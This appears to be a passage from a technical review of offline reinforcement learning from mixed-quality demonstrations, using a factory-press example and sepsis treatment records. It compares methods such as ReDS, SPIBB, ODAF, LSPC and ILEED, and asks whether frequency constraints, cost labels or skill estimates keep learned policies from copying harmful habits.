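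The way the learner collapsed is also surprising, because it is almost the opposite of adopting a novice's habit. Gao and colleagues found that the learner stayed close to the expert's actions throughout. In states that only the random agent had visited, it moved away from that agent's bad actions, as it should, but ended up on actions that nobody had recorded. The value estimates there became so steep that a tiny change in the action produced a huge change in its estimated value, and training broke down.

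TD3BC++ penalizes steep value estimates and imitates recorded actions less closely when they look bad. It still scored 100.2 when 70 percent of the runs were random. This is good evidence that a suitable algorithm with a correct reward can learn well from a log of mostly bad behavior. However, a random agent is an easy case in one respect, because it doesn't keep repeating a dangerous shortcut that earns a high reward. The scores also measure only how well the robot walks and don't cover whether it hurts anyone.

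### The case for wide support

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* that the main problem with pooled data is making the learner stay too close to the average behavior. Their example is driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but when merging onto a highway, some people merge quickly and safely while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A learner should follow the average behavior closely at the light and much less closely when merging, but most methods use the same closeness setting in every state.

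The pull toward common actions that Mao and colleagues found in conservative Q-learning is an example. In a simple problem with a finite number of states and actions, each update changes the value of an action by

−α · [ π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

where π is the learned policy, π_β the behavior policy and α the strength of the constraint. Suppose that in some state the demonstrators choose a wrong action 80 percent of the time and each of four others 5 percent of the time, and one of those four is right. If the learner always chooses the right action, the formula lowers that action's value by 19α and raises the wrong one's by α. That is a handicap of 20α for being right. In a state where everyone already does the right thing, the same formula changes nothing.

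Singh and colleagues reduce the handicap with a method called ReDS. It trains a second distribution, ρ, to find actions that are common in the log but have poor estimated values, and changes the adjustment to

−α · [ (π(a|s) + ρ(a|s)) / (2·π_β(a|s)) − 1 ]

If ρ puts all its weight on the wrong action in the example, the right action loses 9α and the wrong one gains 0.375α, which cuts the handicap from 20α to about 9.4α. The learner can therefore move away from common actions more easily without leaving the data, because the penalty is still unlimited for an action nobody took, where π_β is zero.

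The first test of the idea used a maze of narrow corridors and wide rooms. In the corridors, the demonstrating program always moved toward the goal. In the rooms, it made some random moves and was biased to move away from the goal 80 percent of the time. Conservative Q-learning got stuck at every strength tested, as did a method that imitates recorded actions but gives better ones more weight. ReDS reached the goal in 80 percent of runs.

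They then built larger tests. In four of these, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, using data in which the amount of noise or bias varied with the robot's position. In the others, a robot arm had to put an object in a tray or sort two objects into two bins. The scripts that produced the arm's data grasped reasonably well but had an 85 percent bias toward putting the object in the wrong place.

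| Task | Conservative Q-learning | With ReDS |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy data | 55 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased data | 73 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy data | 42 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased data | 50 | 45 |
| Arm, pick and place | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Arm, sorting (easy) | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Arm, sorting (hard) | 6.1 | 23.1 |

The sorting task most resembles a repeated novice error, because the demonstrator does the first part correctly and then usually makes the same kind of mistake. On the hard version, ReDS nearly quadrupled the success rate but still failed more than three times out of four. On pick and place, both methods did better than the scripts that demonstrated the task, which succeeded only 4 percent of the time.

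The gains were largest where the demonstrator's variability differed most between states, as the argument implies. But the comparison somewhat favors ReDS, because Singh and colleagues tried four values of its extra setting on the mazes while keeping conservative Q-learning's settings from earlier work. They also used the simulator to pick the best policy from each training run. Two older methods that restrict the learner only to the support of the data, BEAR and EDAC, scored 0 on all four mazes, so the learner needs a good way of choosing within the support as well as wide support.

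### When the reward leaves out the harm

The published version of *ReDS* (2023) describes the ideal policy as one that can vary how closely it follows the demonstrators from state to state, as long as it stays within their support. Whether this freedom is good depends on the reward. All of these tests used a correct reward, and none had a separate cost function.

When a part is stuck in the press, reaching in by hand makes up 3 percent of the logged actions and using the tongs 80 percent. Reaching in scores 0.2 higher because the reward counts only output. Conservative Q-learning's formula penalizes a learner that always reaches in by about 33α, which outweighs this lead once α exceeds 0.006. Under ReDS, ρ would give weight to the tongs as the common but lower-scoring action. If it put all its weight on them, the penalty would fall to about 16α, and α would have to be about twice as large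 to keep the learner from reaching in.

The pull toward the average prevents a learner from improving on common mistakes when the reward is right, but gives some protection against rare dangerous actions when the reward leaves out harm. This protection is weaker in states where novices wrote most of the records, because the average there is close to the novices' behavior.

### Logs that record harm

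An experiment that measures harm needs logs that record costs. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides such logs for 38 simulated tasks, including robot control and driving. The logs contain more than 75,000 runs, each with a reward and a separate cost. The demonstrators are computer agents that Liu and colleagues trained under different cost limits, so some are much more reckless than others.

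The benchmark includes filters for changing the mixture. One removes runs within a chosen range of reward and cost. Deleting the runs with low cost and high reward, for example, leaves a log like one from demonstrators who took too many risks. Another filter takes some of the high-cost runs, relabels their cost as low and raises their reward. Liu and colleagues intend this as a test of how well algorithms handle outliers, but the altered runs also resemble a supervised novice's record, which shows a dangerous action, a good result and no sign of harm.

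The benchmark includes a version of BCQ with a cost limit, but no method with a count threshold. None of these experiments with weaker or riskier demonstrators tests a count threshold directly. The nearest test is by Laroche and colleagues, who ran SPIBB with several thresholds on data from a random policy but measured only reward.

A direct test would vary the share of runs from reckless demonstrators and the frequency threshold, train the learner on reward alone, and measure how unsafe its behavior is. The logs from Liu and colleagues would allow this for the tasks with computer agents, if the researcher first grouped similar states and actions so that their frequencies could be counted. With human novices, someone would also have to record which mistakes were dangerous, including those that caused no harm.

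## Clinical records: sepsis treatment limited to common decisions

Records of sepsis treatment can show, at least in part, what a frequency rule does with the decisions of real professionals, which simulated tasks can't. Researchers trained a system on hospital records, limited it to decisions that doctors had made fairly often, and described that limit as a safety feature. Several of the researchers later counted how often the doctors and the system made decisions that experts consider hazardous.

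Sepsis is a severe infection in which the organs begin to fail, often with a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can damage them. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient, so doctors' choices vary widely.

### A threshold of five

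The AI Clinician, which appeared in 2018, learned from about 17,000 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, a database from a teaching hospital in Boston.

1. Describe each patient every four hours by 48 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. Sort these descriptions into 750 groups of similar cases, which serve as the states.
3. Divide the dose of each drug into five levels, from none to the highest quarter of the doses given. This makes 25 possible actions.
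4. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, delete transitions seen fewer than five times, and turn the remaining counts into probabilities.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between.
6. Calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.

The threshold of five is about as low as the ones researchers use with SPIBB, but it may count transitions rather than state-action pairs. A transition also includes the state that follows the action. Suppose doctors gave some dose 200 times in one state, and four of those records led to the death state. A rule that deletes transitions with fewer than five records would remove the four deaths and keep the dose. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule as applying to state-action pairs, which would leave the deaths in the data.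 On either reading, the learner can still choose the dose.

### Frequency as a safety feature

The system's designers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), defended it against critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They write that they designed it with patient safety in mind, for example by limiting it to decisions that clinicians make relatively often. As evidence, they report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the suggested action more than 5 percent of the time.

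This is a modest standard, because with 25 actions to choose from, the average action makes up 4 percent of the choices in a state. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, the suggestion matched at most 5 percent of decisions.

Komorowski and colleagues also report an average of 14.4 steps per patient, which works out to about 260 training records per state. Five records are therefore about 2 percent of a typical state's total. If the rule counts state-action pairs, a habit as common as reaching into the press by hand (3 percent) would usually pass.

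The limit protects against doses that look good only because one or two lucky patients received them. But a count can't screen out harmful doses that doctors give often, and the designers offer no evidence that the limit does. They stress that the AI Clinician is a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly.

### The dispute over untreated patients

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the system to see what it would advise. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during long periods when blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 millimeters of mercury.

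Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a single, hand-picked patient and a different model. The re-creation used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. They are right that the re-creation can't establish how the original model behaves. They also point out that the patient's real clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. They call this decision very unusual and say external factors probably explain it. The learner's inaction may therefore have had a precedent in the record.

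The two groups also disagreed about how to score the policy. Nobody could try it on patients, so the designers used *importance sampling*, which estimates a policy's value from patients whose real treatment happened to resemble its advice. Each patient's outcome receives the weight

weight = Π_t π_AI(a_t|s_t) / π_clin(a_t|s_t)

where the product runs over all steps of the stay, π_AI is the learned policy and π_clin the clinicians' estimated behavior policy. The designers gave the suggested action a probability of 99 percent and divided the last 1 percent among the other 24.

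Suppose that in a given patient state, 5 percent of clinicians choose the suggested action and 50 percent choose a different one. A patient who received the suggested action is weighted by 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, for that step. A patient who received the more common action is weighted by 0.0004/0.5, or about 0.0008. If the two stays are otherwise alike, the first patient counts about 24,000 times as much as the second.

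Jeter and colleagues object that this favors the learned policy. When very sick patients die despite good care, their deaths lower the clinicians' score but hardly affect the score of a policy that would have treated them differently. They also noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the clinicians in most of the designers' 500 trial models.

The designers answered that the no-drug score comes only from patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. This is a good explanation, but it confirms that the method can give a high score to a policy that would be disastrous for sick patients. The designers are also right that the AI Clinician doesn't resemble the no-drug policy, since it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. Results changed considerably with the scoring method and problem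 set-up, and policies that act at random sometimes beat trained ones.

Jeter and colleagues also criticize the four-hour steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives vasopressors. The summary of that step may then show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor, which makes appropriate treatment look unnecessary.

### Four hazardous decisions

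Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including three of the AI Clinician's designers, tested the system for specific hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. With other clinical experts, they defined four decisions that probably give a patient too little or too much of a drug, and counted them in 984,269 records from MIMIC-III. Blood pressure here means the average pressure in the arteries. The pressure in the large veins near the heart roughly indicates how much fluid the circulation holds.

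| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Records with the condition | Clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressors, little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure at most 55, low venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Blood pressure at least 75, high venous pressure, over 10 liters of fluid retained | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

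Most decisions left very low pressure almost untreated, so this inaction may have been less unusual than Komorowski and colleagues had said. It would also pass any of the frequency-based safeguards. In a state that contained only such patients, the inaction might cover two of the 25 actions, giving no drugs at all or giving only the lowest dose of fluid. One of the two must then make up at least 27 percent of decisions, while no other action can exceed 46 percent. That action is therefore at least 0.58 times as frequent as the most common one, and BCQ's cutoff of 0.3 admits it.

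The vasopressor overdose is a less clear case. If its 2,986 records were spread evenly over 750 states and five fluid levels, each pair of state and fluid level would average less than one record. But patients on the highest dose probably cluster in a few states, so some pairs may still pass a count threshold. A relative threshold would be more likely to reject them.

Overall, clinicians made one of the four decisions in 21,489 records, or 2.2 percent. (The table's rows add up to 22,489. Festor and colleagues don't explain the difference of exactly 1,000, which could come from records that fall under two hazards or from a misprint.) The AI Clinician chose them 20,079 times on the same records. It did better than clinicians on three of the hazards, but the difference was not statistically significant for the fourth, low blood pressure combined with low venous pressure. The tests overstate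 the certainty because they treat records as independent, even though many come from the same patient.

The system therefore improved slightly on the people it learned from, but the limit to common decisions still allowed it to make 93 percent as many hazardous choices as they did.

### Retraining with a penalty

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician in the training data had made one of the four decisions. They found this amount by trial and error. The retrained system made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12 percent fewer than clinicians but only 6 percent fewer than the original system.

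Clinicians made 6,859 hazardous decisions of the other three kinds. If the retrained system made no more of those than clinicians did, as the reported comparisons suggest, at least 12,070 of its hazardous choices left very low blood pressure almost untreated. That is at least 41 percent of all records with blood pressure that low.

Coarse states may explain why a large penalty had such a small effect. Suppose a state contains 100 records in which doctors gave no drugs, and the pressure was below 55 in ten of them. The penalty applies to those ten, so it lowers the average value of giving no drugs by only 3 points. If the learner estimates that giving no drugs is otherwise worth 5 points more than treatment, it will still recommend no drugs for all 100, because the policy has one recommendation per state. Festor and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

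They conclude that the penalty improved safety without substantially reducing performance. Safety did improve by their own measure, but the claim about performance is weaker because it depends on importance sampling. That method gave median values of 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. If the score was still 100 for survival and -100 for death, a value of 99.5 would mean only one patient in 400 died, but more than one in five died in the AI Clinician's data. The retrained system's lower value is less of a concern, since the new penalties reduce the score by design.

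### Whose decisions were they?

None of this shows that the hazardous decisions were novice errors, or even that all of them were errors. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less sick, with fewer failing organs and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The doctors may have judged that these patients could tolerate low pressure. Some apparent overdoses may also have been justified, because certain patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

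Other decisions look more like mistakes. Sicker patients were more likely to receive the highest vasopressor dose when their blood pressure was high, and Festor and colleagues suggest that staff may have left them on a dose they had needed earlier. Patients who produced little urine were more likely to receive excessive fluid. Doctors commonly give fluid in that situation, although it may do harm without helping the kidneys. A shared false belief that fluid helps could lead doctors to repeat this error.

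Komorowski and colleagues hint that inexperience matters. They describe frequent, often excessive fluid doses that improve blood pressure and urine output in the short term, and say that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". They make this remark as specialists in the field and do not support it with a count.

The studies can't answer the question because their variables describe the patient and the treatment, not the person who chose it. MIMIC-III lists job titles for staff who made entries, but a nurse often enters a dose that a doctor chose, and a title doesn't give years of experience. Splitting the data by hospital unit is easier. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats six intensive care units in MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the database, as separate sources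 with 2,282 to 5,800 patient records each. That can reveal differences between units, but each unit's records would still mix beginners with experts.

Recorded outcomes may not identify the harmful decisions either. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained 81 models, using data from 33,779 patients, to predict how much sicker or healthier a patient would be 6, 12 or 18 hours later. The models predicted about equally well with or without treatment information. Uniform treatment doesn't explain this result, because doses varied and were hard to predict.

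Park and colleagues suggest that unrecorded differences between patients, or chance, may affect outcomes more than the choice of dose. They also admit that better models might have found an effect of dose. If their first explanation is right, a learner would have trouble telling a harmful habit from a harmless one even with thousands of examples. As with the worn brake on the press, a decision can look safe because doctors make it mostly for patients with some unrecorded advantage.

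### Rarity as a stand-in for danger

Satija and colleagues started from the opposite worry, that learned sepsis policies recommend aggressive doses doctors rarely give. In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. An ordinary learner that maximized survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722, including large doses in 295. One possible reason, described by Park and colleagues, is that common treatments have poor average outcomes in very sick patients, while a rare treatment can have a high estimated value that is mostly noise.

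Satija and colleagues kept the rare actions in the data but gave them their own penalty: 10 points for any action recorded fewer than ten times in that state. Their method extends the soft version of SPIBB to several objectives and requires the new policy to do at least as well as clinicians on each. The user also chooses how much weight to give each objective. These are the main estimates, where a lower rarity penalty means closer adherence to common practice:

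| Policy | Survival score | Rarity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary learner, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary learner, equal weights | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, rarity only | 76.1 | 0.07 |

When the user asked only for survival, the constraint kept the learner from using rare treatments more often than clinicians did, but removed most of the estimated gain. With equal weights, the ordinary learner did just as well, so the penalty was enough without the constraint. At those weights, multi-objective SPIBB recommended vasopressors in only 93 of the 722 states.

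If the extra vasopressors were artifacts of small samples, this is a clear improvement. But the penalty measures only unfamiliarity. The clinicians' figure of 13.6 implies about 1.4 rare choices per patient, and some of those were presumably good responses to unusual cases. Leaving low blood pressure untreated incurs no penalty wherever doctors have done it ten times. Since the penalty favors giving no vasopressors, it could even make that hazard more common. Satija and colleagues didn't count Festor's hazards, so we don't know whether it did.

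They also tried a stricter filter that deleted every state-action pair with fewer than 100 records. The ordinary learner's survival score fell to 11.3, compared with 66.0 for clinicians. Their own method, which used the same 100-record cutoff to define rare pairs but deleted nothing, scored 86.8. An average state in their training data probably had under 300 records, so the filter would have kept an action only if it made up about a third of them. Raising a count threshold far enough to exclude common mistakes may therefore exclude most useful treatments first.

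All these scores are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the policies are ready for patients. Their guarantee also assumes that a single known policy produced the data. A hospital's pooled log contains data from several unknown policies of different quality, a case they leave to future work.

### Copying the end of treatment

Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because a patient is dying and the aim has changed from survival to comfort. In the record, this looks like a decision to give a very sick patient less treatment. The AI Clinician's designers tried to exclude such cases by removing patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some dying patients remained, and that their records would raise the count of hazardous decisions and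 mislead the learner.

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested two newer systems for this problem. One is a medical decision transformer, which learns to reproduce clinicians' doses from the patient's history, including earlier doses. The other uses only the patient's condition, not earlier doses, and also learns from estimated long-term value.

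The imitator did better on the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, against 0.0742 for the other system, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 against 63.4. Ren and Liao then changed the lactate level in the patients' records to 15 values in turn, from low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. Because guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment, Ren and Liao expected the recommended doses to rise.

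The other system's doses rose steadily by about 10 percent, while the imitator's fell by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels and then partly recovered. A further test compared lowering blood pressure alone with lowering it while worsening signs of failure in several organs. On MIMIC-IV patients, the imitator recommended less vasopressor when the signs of organ failure were also worse, while the other system recommended more.

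This is good evidence that agreement with clinicians can hide dangerous advice. The explanation is less certain, because the records don't identify which patients had moved to comfort care, so Ren and Liao couldn't check whether the imitator had learned from those patients. A patient with extreme lactate and otherwise unchanged readings may also be unlike anyone in the data. The two systems differ in several ways, so the test can't show which difference mattered.

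If the explanation is right, the harmful pattern comes from a decision that was appropriate for the patient it was made for, so screening out beginners would not remove the pattern.

The second system also reverses a frequency-based safeguard by giving rarer actions more weight in training. Each record's weight is one divided by the estimated probability of the clinician's action, limited to between 0.1 and 10. If the actions were discrete choices instead of continuous doses, one that clinicians chose 80 percent of the time would get a weight of 1.25, and one they chose 3 percent of the time would get the maximum of 10. This weighting reduces the influence of common habits, but it amplifies rare mistakes as much as rare good decisions.

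Other recent treatment policies still stay close to what clinicians do. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a language model trained on clinicians' decisions to propose doses and a value estimate to select among them, much as BCQ does for a robot arm. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports agreement with clinicians alongside separate measures of quality and safety. A policy that left low blood pressure untreated as often as clinicians do would score well on agreement.

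### Would a doctor stop it?

The AI Clinician's designers intended it to advise doctors, who could refuse a dangerous dose. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients, chose doses, and then saw advice on a screen. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

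The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. They would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92 percent, so about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations went unchallenged. They would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe ones. Doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience would have stopped 79 percent of unsafe recommendations and more experienced doctors 83 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

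These results are encouraging, but the researchers wrote the advice themselves and made the unsafe doses extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues note that this design may overstate how often doctors would intervene. Doctors would find it harder to catch a learned policy that copies common hazards, because its advice would often match what they were about to do. In MIMIC-III, clinicians left very low blood pressure almost untreated more than half the time, so many of them might see nothing wrong with a recommendation to do the same.

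The less experienced doctors asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors. If they do the same on a real ward, many of the doses recorded under a junior doctor's name are partly a senior's decision. Even if a log recorded every prescriber's experience, researchers could not reliably tell from it whose judgment each dose reflects.

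## Tests of remedies: outcomes, hazard labels and demonstrator skill

A count of how often an action appears doesn't show whose judgment it reflects, where it led, whether it harmed anyone or whether skilled people avoid it. Researchers have tried to add each of these. We can test how much each addition helps in the example of the part stuck in the press, where 15 of 500 records show someone reaching in by hand, and in the four exceptions: the reward omits the harm, a supervisor prevents it, the recorded state hides the danger, or the harm is too rare to appear.

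### Judging an action by where it leads

A support constraint forbids every action that nobody took, even a good one. *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this constraint with Outcome-Driven Action Flexibility (ODAF), which permits an action, recorded or not, if the state that follows resembles the recorded states.

1. Train a model on the log to predict the next state.
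2. Train several value networks on the same log. They tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their estimates measures unfamiliarity.
3. Shift a recorded state slightly, let the policy choose an action, and predict where it leads.
4. Penalize the policy according to the spread in that predicted state.

Averaged over 15 logs from simulated walking robots, ODAF scored 87.9, against 86.2 for the next best method and 67.4 for conservative Q-learning. On six maze tasks it averaged 71.9, against 64.3 for the next best. It also did better than three other methods when random behavior made up 50 to 90 percent of the data. It seems to learn well from poor data, but its lead on the walking robots was small, each score comes from four random seeds, and none of the tests measured harm.

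Jiang and colleagues call a policy safe if it always stays within the recorded states. To check that their penalty detects unsafe outcomes, they compared actions that lead from one recorded state to a similar one with actions chosen at random. The penalty was clearly higher for the random actions, which confirms only that it detects unfamiliar outcomes. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan also use the word "safety" in the name of a related method, "Density-Aware Safety Perception".

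Reaching into the press usually ends with the part free and the line running, a very common state. ODAF would therefore permit it with 15 records of it or with three, and even with none if the model predicted the result correctly. A count threshold at least keeps a rare error from becoming more frequent.

Recording injuries as a separate state would not reliably solve this. If no injury has followed a reach in the log, the prediction model is unlikely to predict one. If injuries have followed, the injured state is in the log, so the strict version of the rule counts it as safe. The version with value networks is a little better, because it would still penalize the injured state as unfamiliar if the log held only a handful of injuries. That penalty would shrink as novices had more accidents.

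ODAF is more useful when the demonstrations leave out an action that achieves the same outcome. If a night shift of trainees never used the tongs, a support constraint would forbid the tongs forever, while ODAF could permit them because they also free the part. ODAF doesn't fix any of the four exceptions, and a supervisor makes the problem worse by causing dangerous actions to have ordinary outcomes.

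### A limit on recorded harm

Another remedy is to record harm as a cost and limit it directly. The engineer sets a limit, κ, on the expected total cost, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that stays within that limit.

This requirement can conflict with the rule of staying near the data. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls a log "tempting" if it comes from policies that earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. A learner that imitates such a log will tend to break the limit. The researchers first tried giving more weight to low-cost, high-reward runs. This worked when the log covered a wide range of behavior, but not when it was tempting, because a tempting log didn't contain the safe runs that needed more weight.

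Yao and colleagues therefore train a generative model to produce new runs with a chosen cost and reward. Other models trained on the same log supply the actions, rewards and costs for these runs. They report that learners trained on the resulting data beat established methods while meeting the cost limits. When harm goes unrecorded, though, adding generated runs could be worse than leaving the log alone. If nobody recorded injuries from reaching in, the cost model will assign reaching in a cost of about zero, and the generator can then produce any number of examples that look harmless.

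Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the cost into a deduction from the reward:

r′ = r − λ · (c − (1 − γ) · κ)

Here c is the cost and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between training a policy with the current λ and adjusting λ. The practical version chooses λ from a fixed list of values. Two values were enough to match the best existing methods, and using more than five added little.

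Reaching in earns 0.2 more than using the tongs. If reaching in injures someone in 20 percent of uses, any penalty above 1 per injury makes the tongs the better choice. Choosing a limit on injuries is harder. A limit of one injury per 100 visits to the stuck-part state allows the learner to reach in on 5 percent of visits, which is more often than the operators did.

A supervisor makes this much worse. If a supervisor had prevented 90 percent of the injuries, the log would show two injuries per 100 reaches. The learner could then reach in on half of its visits and appear to meet the factory's limit of one injury per 100 visits. Without the supervisor, it would cause about ten.

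### Learning a safe range of actions

In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present LSPC, a method that first learns which actions cause little harm and only then optimizes for reward.

1. Estimate the future reward and the future cost of the recorded actions.
2. Train a generative model to reproduce recorded actions from short numerical codes, giving more weight to actions with low future cost.
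3. Keep only the codes that the model treats as most likely. These should produce typical low-cost actions.
4. Train a policy to pick the code with the highest expected reward within that range.

The weight in step 2 is

weight = exp( λ · [V_c(s) − Q_c(s,a)] )

where Q_c is the expected future cost of the action, V_c is that of the state, and λ (a different quantity from the price above) controls how strongly costs count.

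We can calculate how this affects reaching in if we take λ = 5, use the state's average cost for V_c and ignore later steps. The effect depends heavily on what someone has labeled.

| What the labels mark as a cost of 1 | Average cost of reaching in | Its share of the data after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Every reach into a live press | 1 | 0.02% |
| Every injury, no supervisor | 0.2 | 1.1% |
| Every injury, supervisor prevents 90 percent | 0.02 | 2.7% |
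| Nothing | 0 | 3% |

Labeling the act works far better than labeling the injury. An engineer could partly correct for this by giving each injury a penalty of 50, which would bring the third row down to 0.02 percent as well. But if injuries are rare, the log may contain none, and the penalty would then have no effect.

Koirala and colleagues tested LSPC on 28 of the simulated tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark of logs with costs. These are the results, averaged over three cost limits and three random seeds per task. We calculated the overall reward averages from the results for each task.

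| Method | Tasks within the cost limit, of 28 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 28 | 0.54 |
| LSPC without the search for reward | 27 | 0.43 |
| FISOR, which tries to avoid violations in every state | 28 | 0.34 |
| Behavior cloning on safe runs only | 24 | 0.35 |
| Decision transformer given a target cost and reward | 18 | 0.54 |

LSPC's results are strong evidence that cost labels help when they are complete. The method earned as much reward as the decision transformer and, on average, stayed within the limit on every task, though individual runs may have exceeded it. It also did better than copying only the safe runs, probably because the unsafe runs contain useful actions too.

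The theory gives less reassurance. With a largest single cost of C_m, Koirala and colleagues prove that the policy exceeds its cost limit by at most

(2·C_m / (1 − γ)²) · ( √(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2) )

where ε₁ limits how far the learned policy can differ from the low-cost one, and ε₂ how far the low-cost policy can differ from the best one. With γ = 0.95 and C_m = 1, the first factor is 800, but the total discounted cost can never exceed 20. If ε₁ and ε₂ are equal, both must be below about 0.0003 before the formula rules anything out.

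### Who supplies the labels

In these benchmarks the simulator computes the safety cost of every step, so every step is labelled with no extra work. A factory needs a sensor or a person to do the labelling. A sensor that detects a hand past the guard while the power is on would label every reach, whether or not anyone got hurt. These labels resolve the first, second and fourth exceptions, because they don't depend on the reward, the supervisor or an accident.

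It also solves the worn-brake problem, if the factory accepts a ban on all reaching. If a reviewer instead listened to the recordings and marked only the reaches made under a worn brake, one record in 15 would be marked. The learner's input doesn't include the sound of the brake, so it would treat all reaches as one action with an average cost of about 0.07. LSPC's weighting would then leave reaching at 2.2 percent of the data.

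Reviewing every record takes time, so the factory might have an experienced operator mark undesirable examples in a sample, then train the learner to avoid them. If the operator checks 50 of the 500 records at random, the sample has about a 20 percent chance of containing none of the 15 reaches. If it contains a few, treating the other 450 records as good would still leave most of the reaches in the data as good examples. It is better to write a rule based on the marked reaches and search the whole log with it, provided the log has a field that the rule can use.

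Reviewers can also share the mistake. If doctors wrongly believe that extra fluid helps the kidneys, a doctor who labels the data may approve decisions that should be penalized. Festor and colleagues penalized four hazards in sepsis treatment, so the retrained system could learn only about those four.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, avoid cost labels altogether. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, assumes that experts acted safely under rules that nobody wrote down. A classifier estimates the probability I(s) that a state belongs to the experts' states, and the reward becomes

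R = I(s) · r_task + (1 − I(s)) · r_safety

where r_task is the ordinary reward and r_safety is a penalty. The learner thus earns its normal reward in familiar states and a penalty elsewhere. The method also limits the value of an action in an unfamiliar state by comparing it with what the experts did in the closest state they visited. Papadopoulos and Vouros designed this step by step, instead of rejecting a whole run over one unfamiliar state, so that a learner can find its way back to safety.

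The method still needs someone to select the experts, which means labeling people instead of actions. Even with a perfect selection, it would miss reaching into the press if the log recorded only "part stuck" and "part free", because the experts visited both states and the classifier classifies only states, not the action between them. SafeQIL also learns by acting in the environment, which the factory was trying to avoid.

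### Estimating who is skilled

Nobody may know in advance who the experts are. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, try to work it out from behavior. Their method, ILEED, needs to know which person made each recording, but not how good that person is. It models the choices of demonstrator i in state s as

π_i(a|s) = ρ_i(s) · π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|

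where π* is the ideal policy, |A| is the number of actions and ρ_i(s) is a skill level between 0 and 1. A person with skill 0.7 follows the ideal policy 70 percent of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. Training searches for the ideal policy and the skill levels that make the recorded actions most probable. The skill level can depend on the state, since someone may be expert at one job and new to another.

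ILEED worked very well in simulations built on this assumption. In a small grid world with moving obstacles, where nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 and behavior cloning earned 0.18. For a harder test, Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from about ten million online chess games. They sorted the players into five groups by rating, and the estimated skill levels rose with rating, from 0.9207 to 0.9329.

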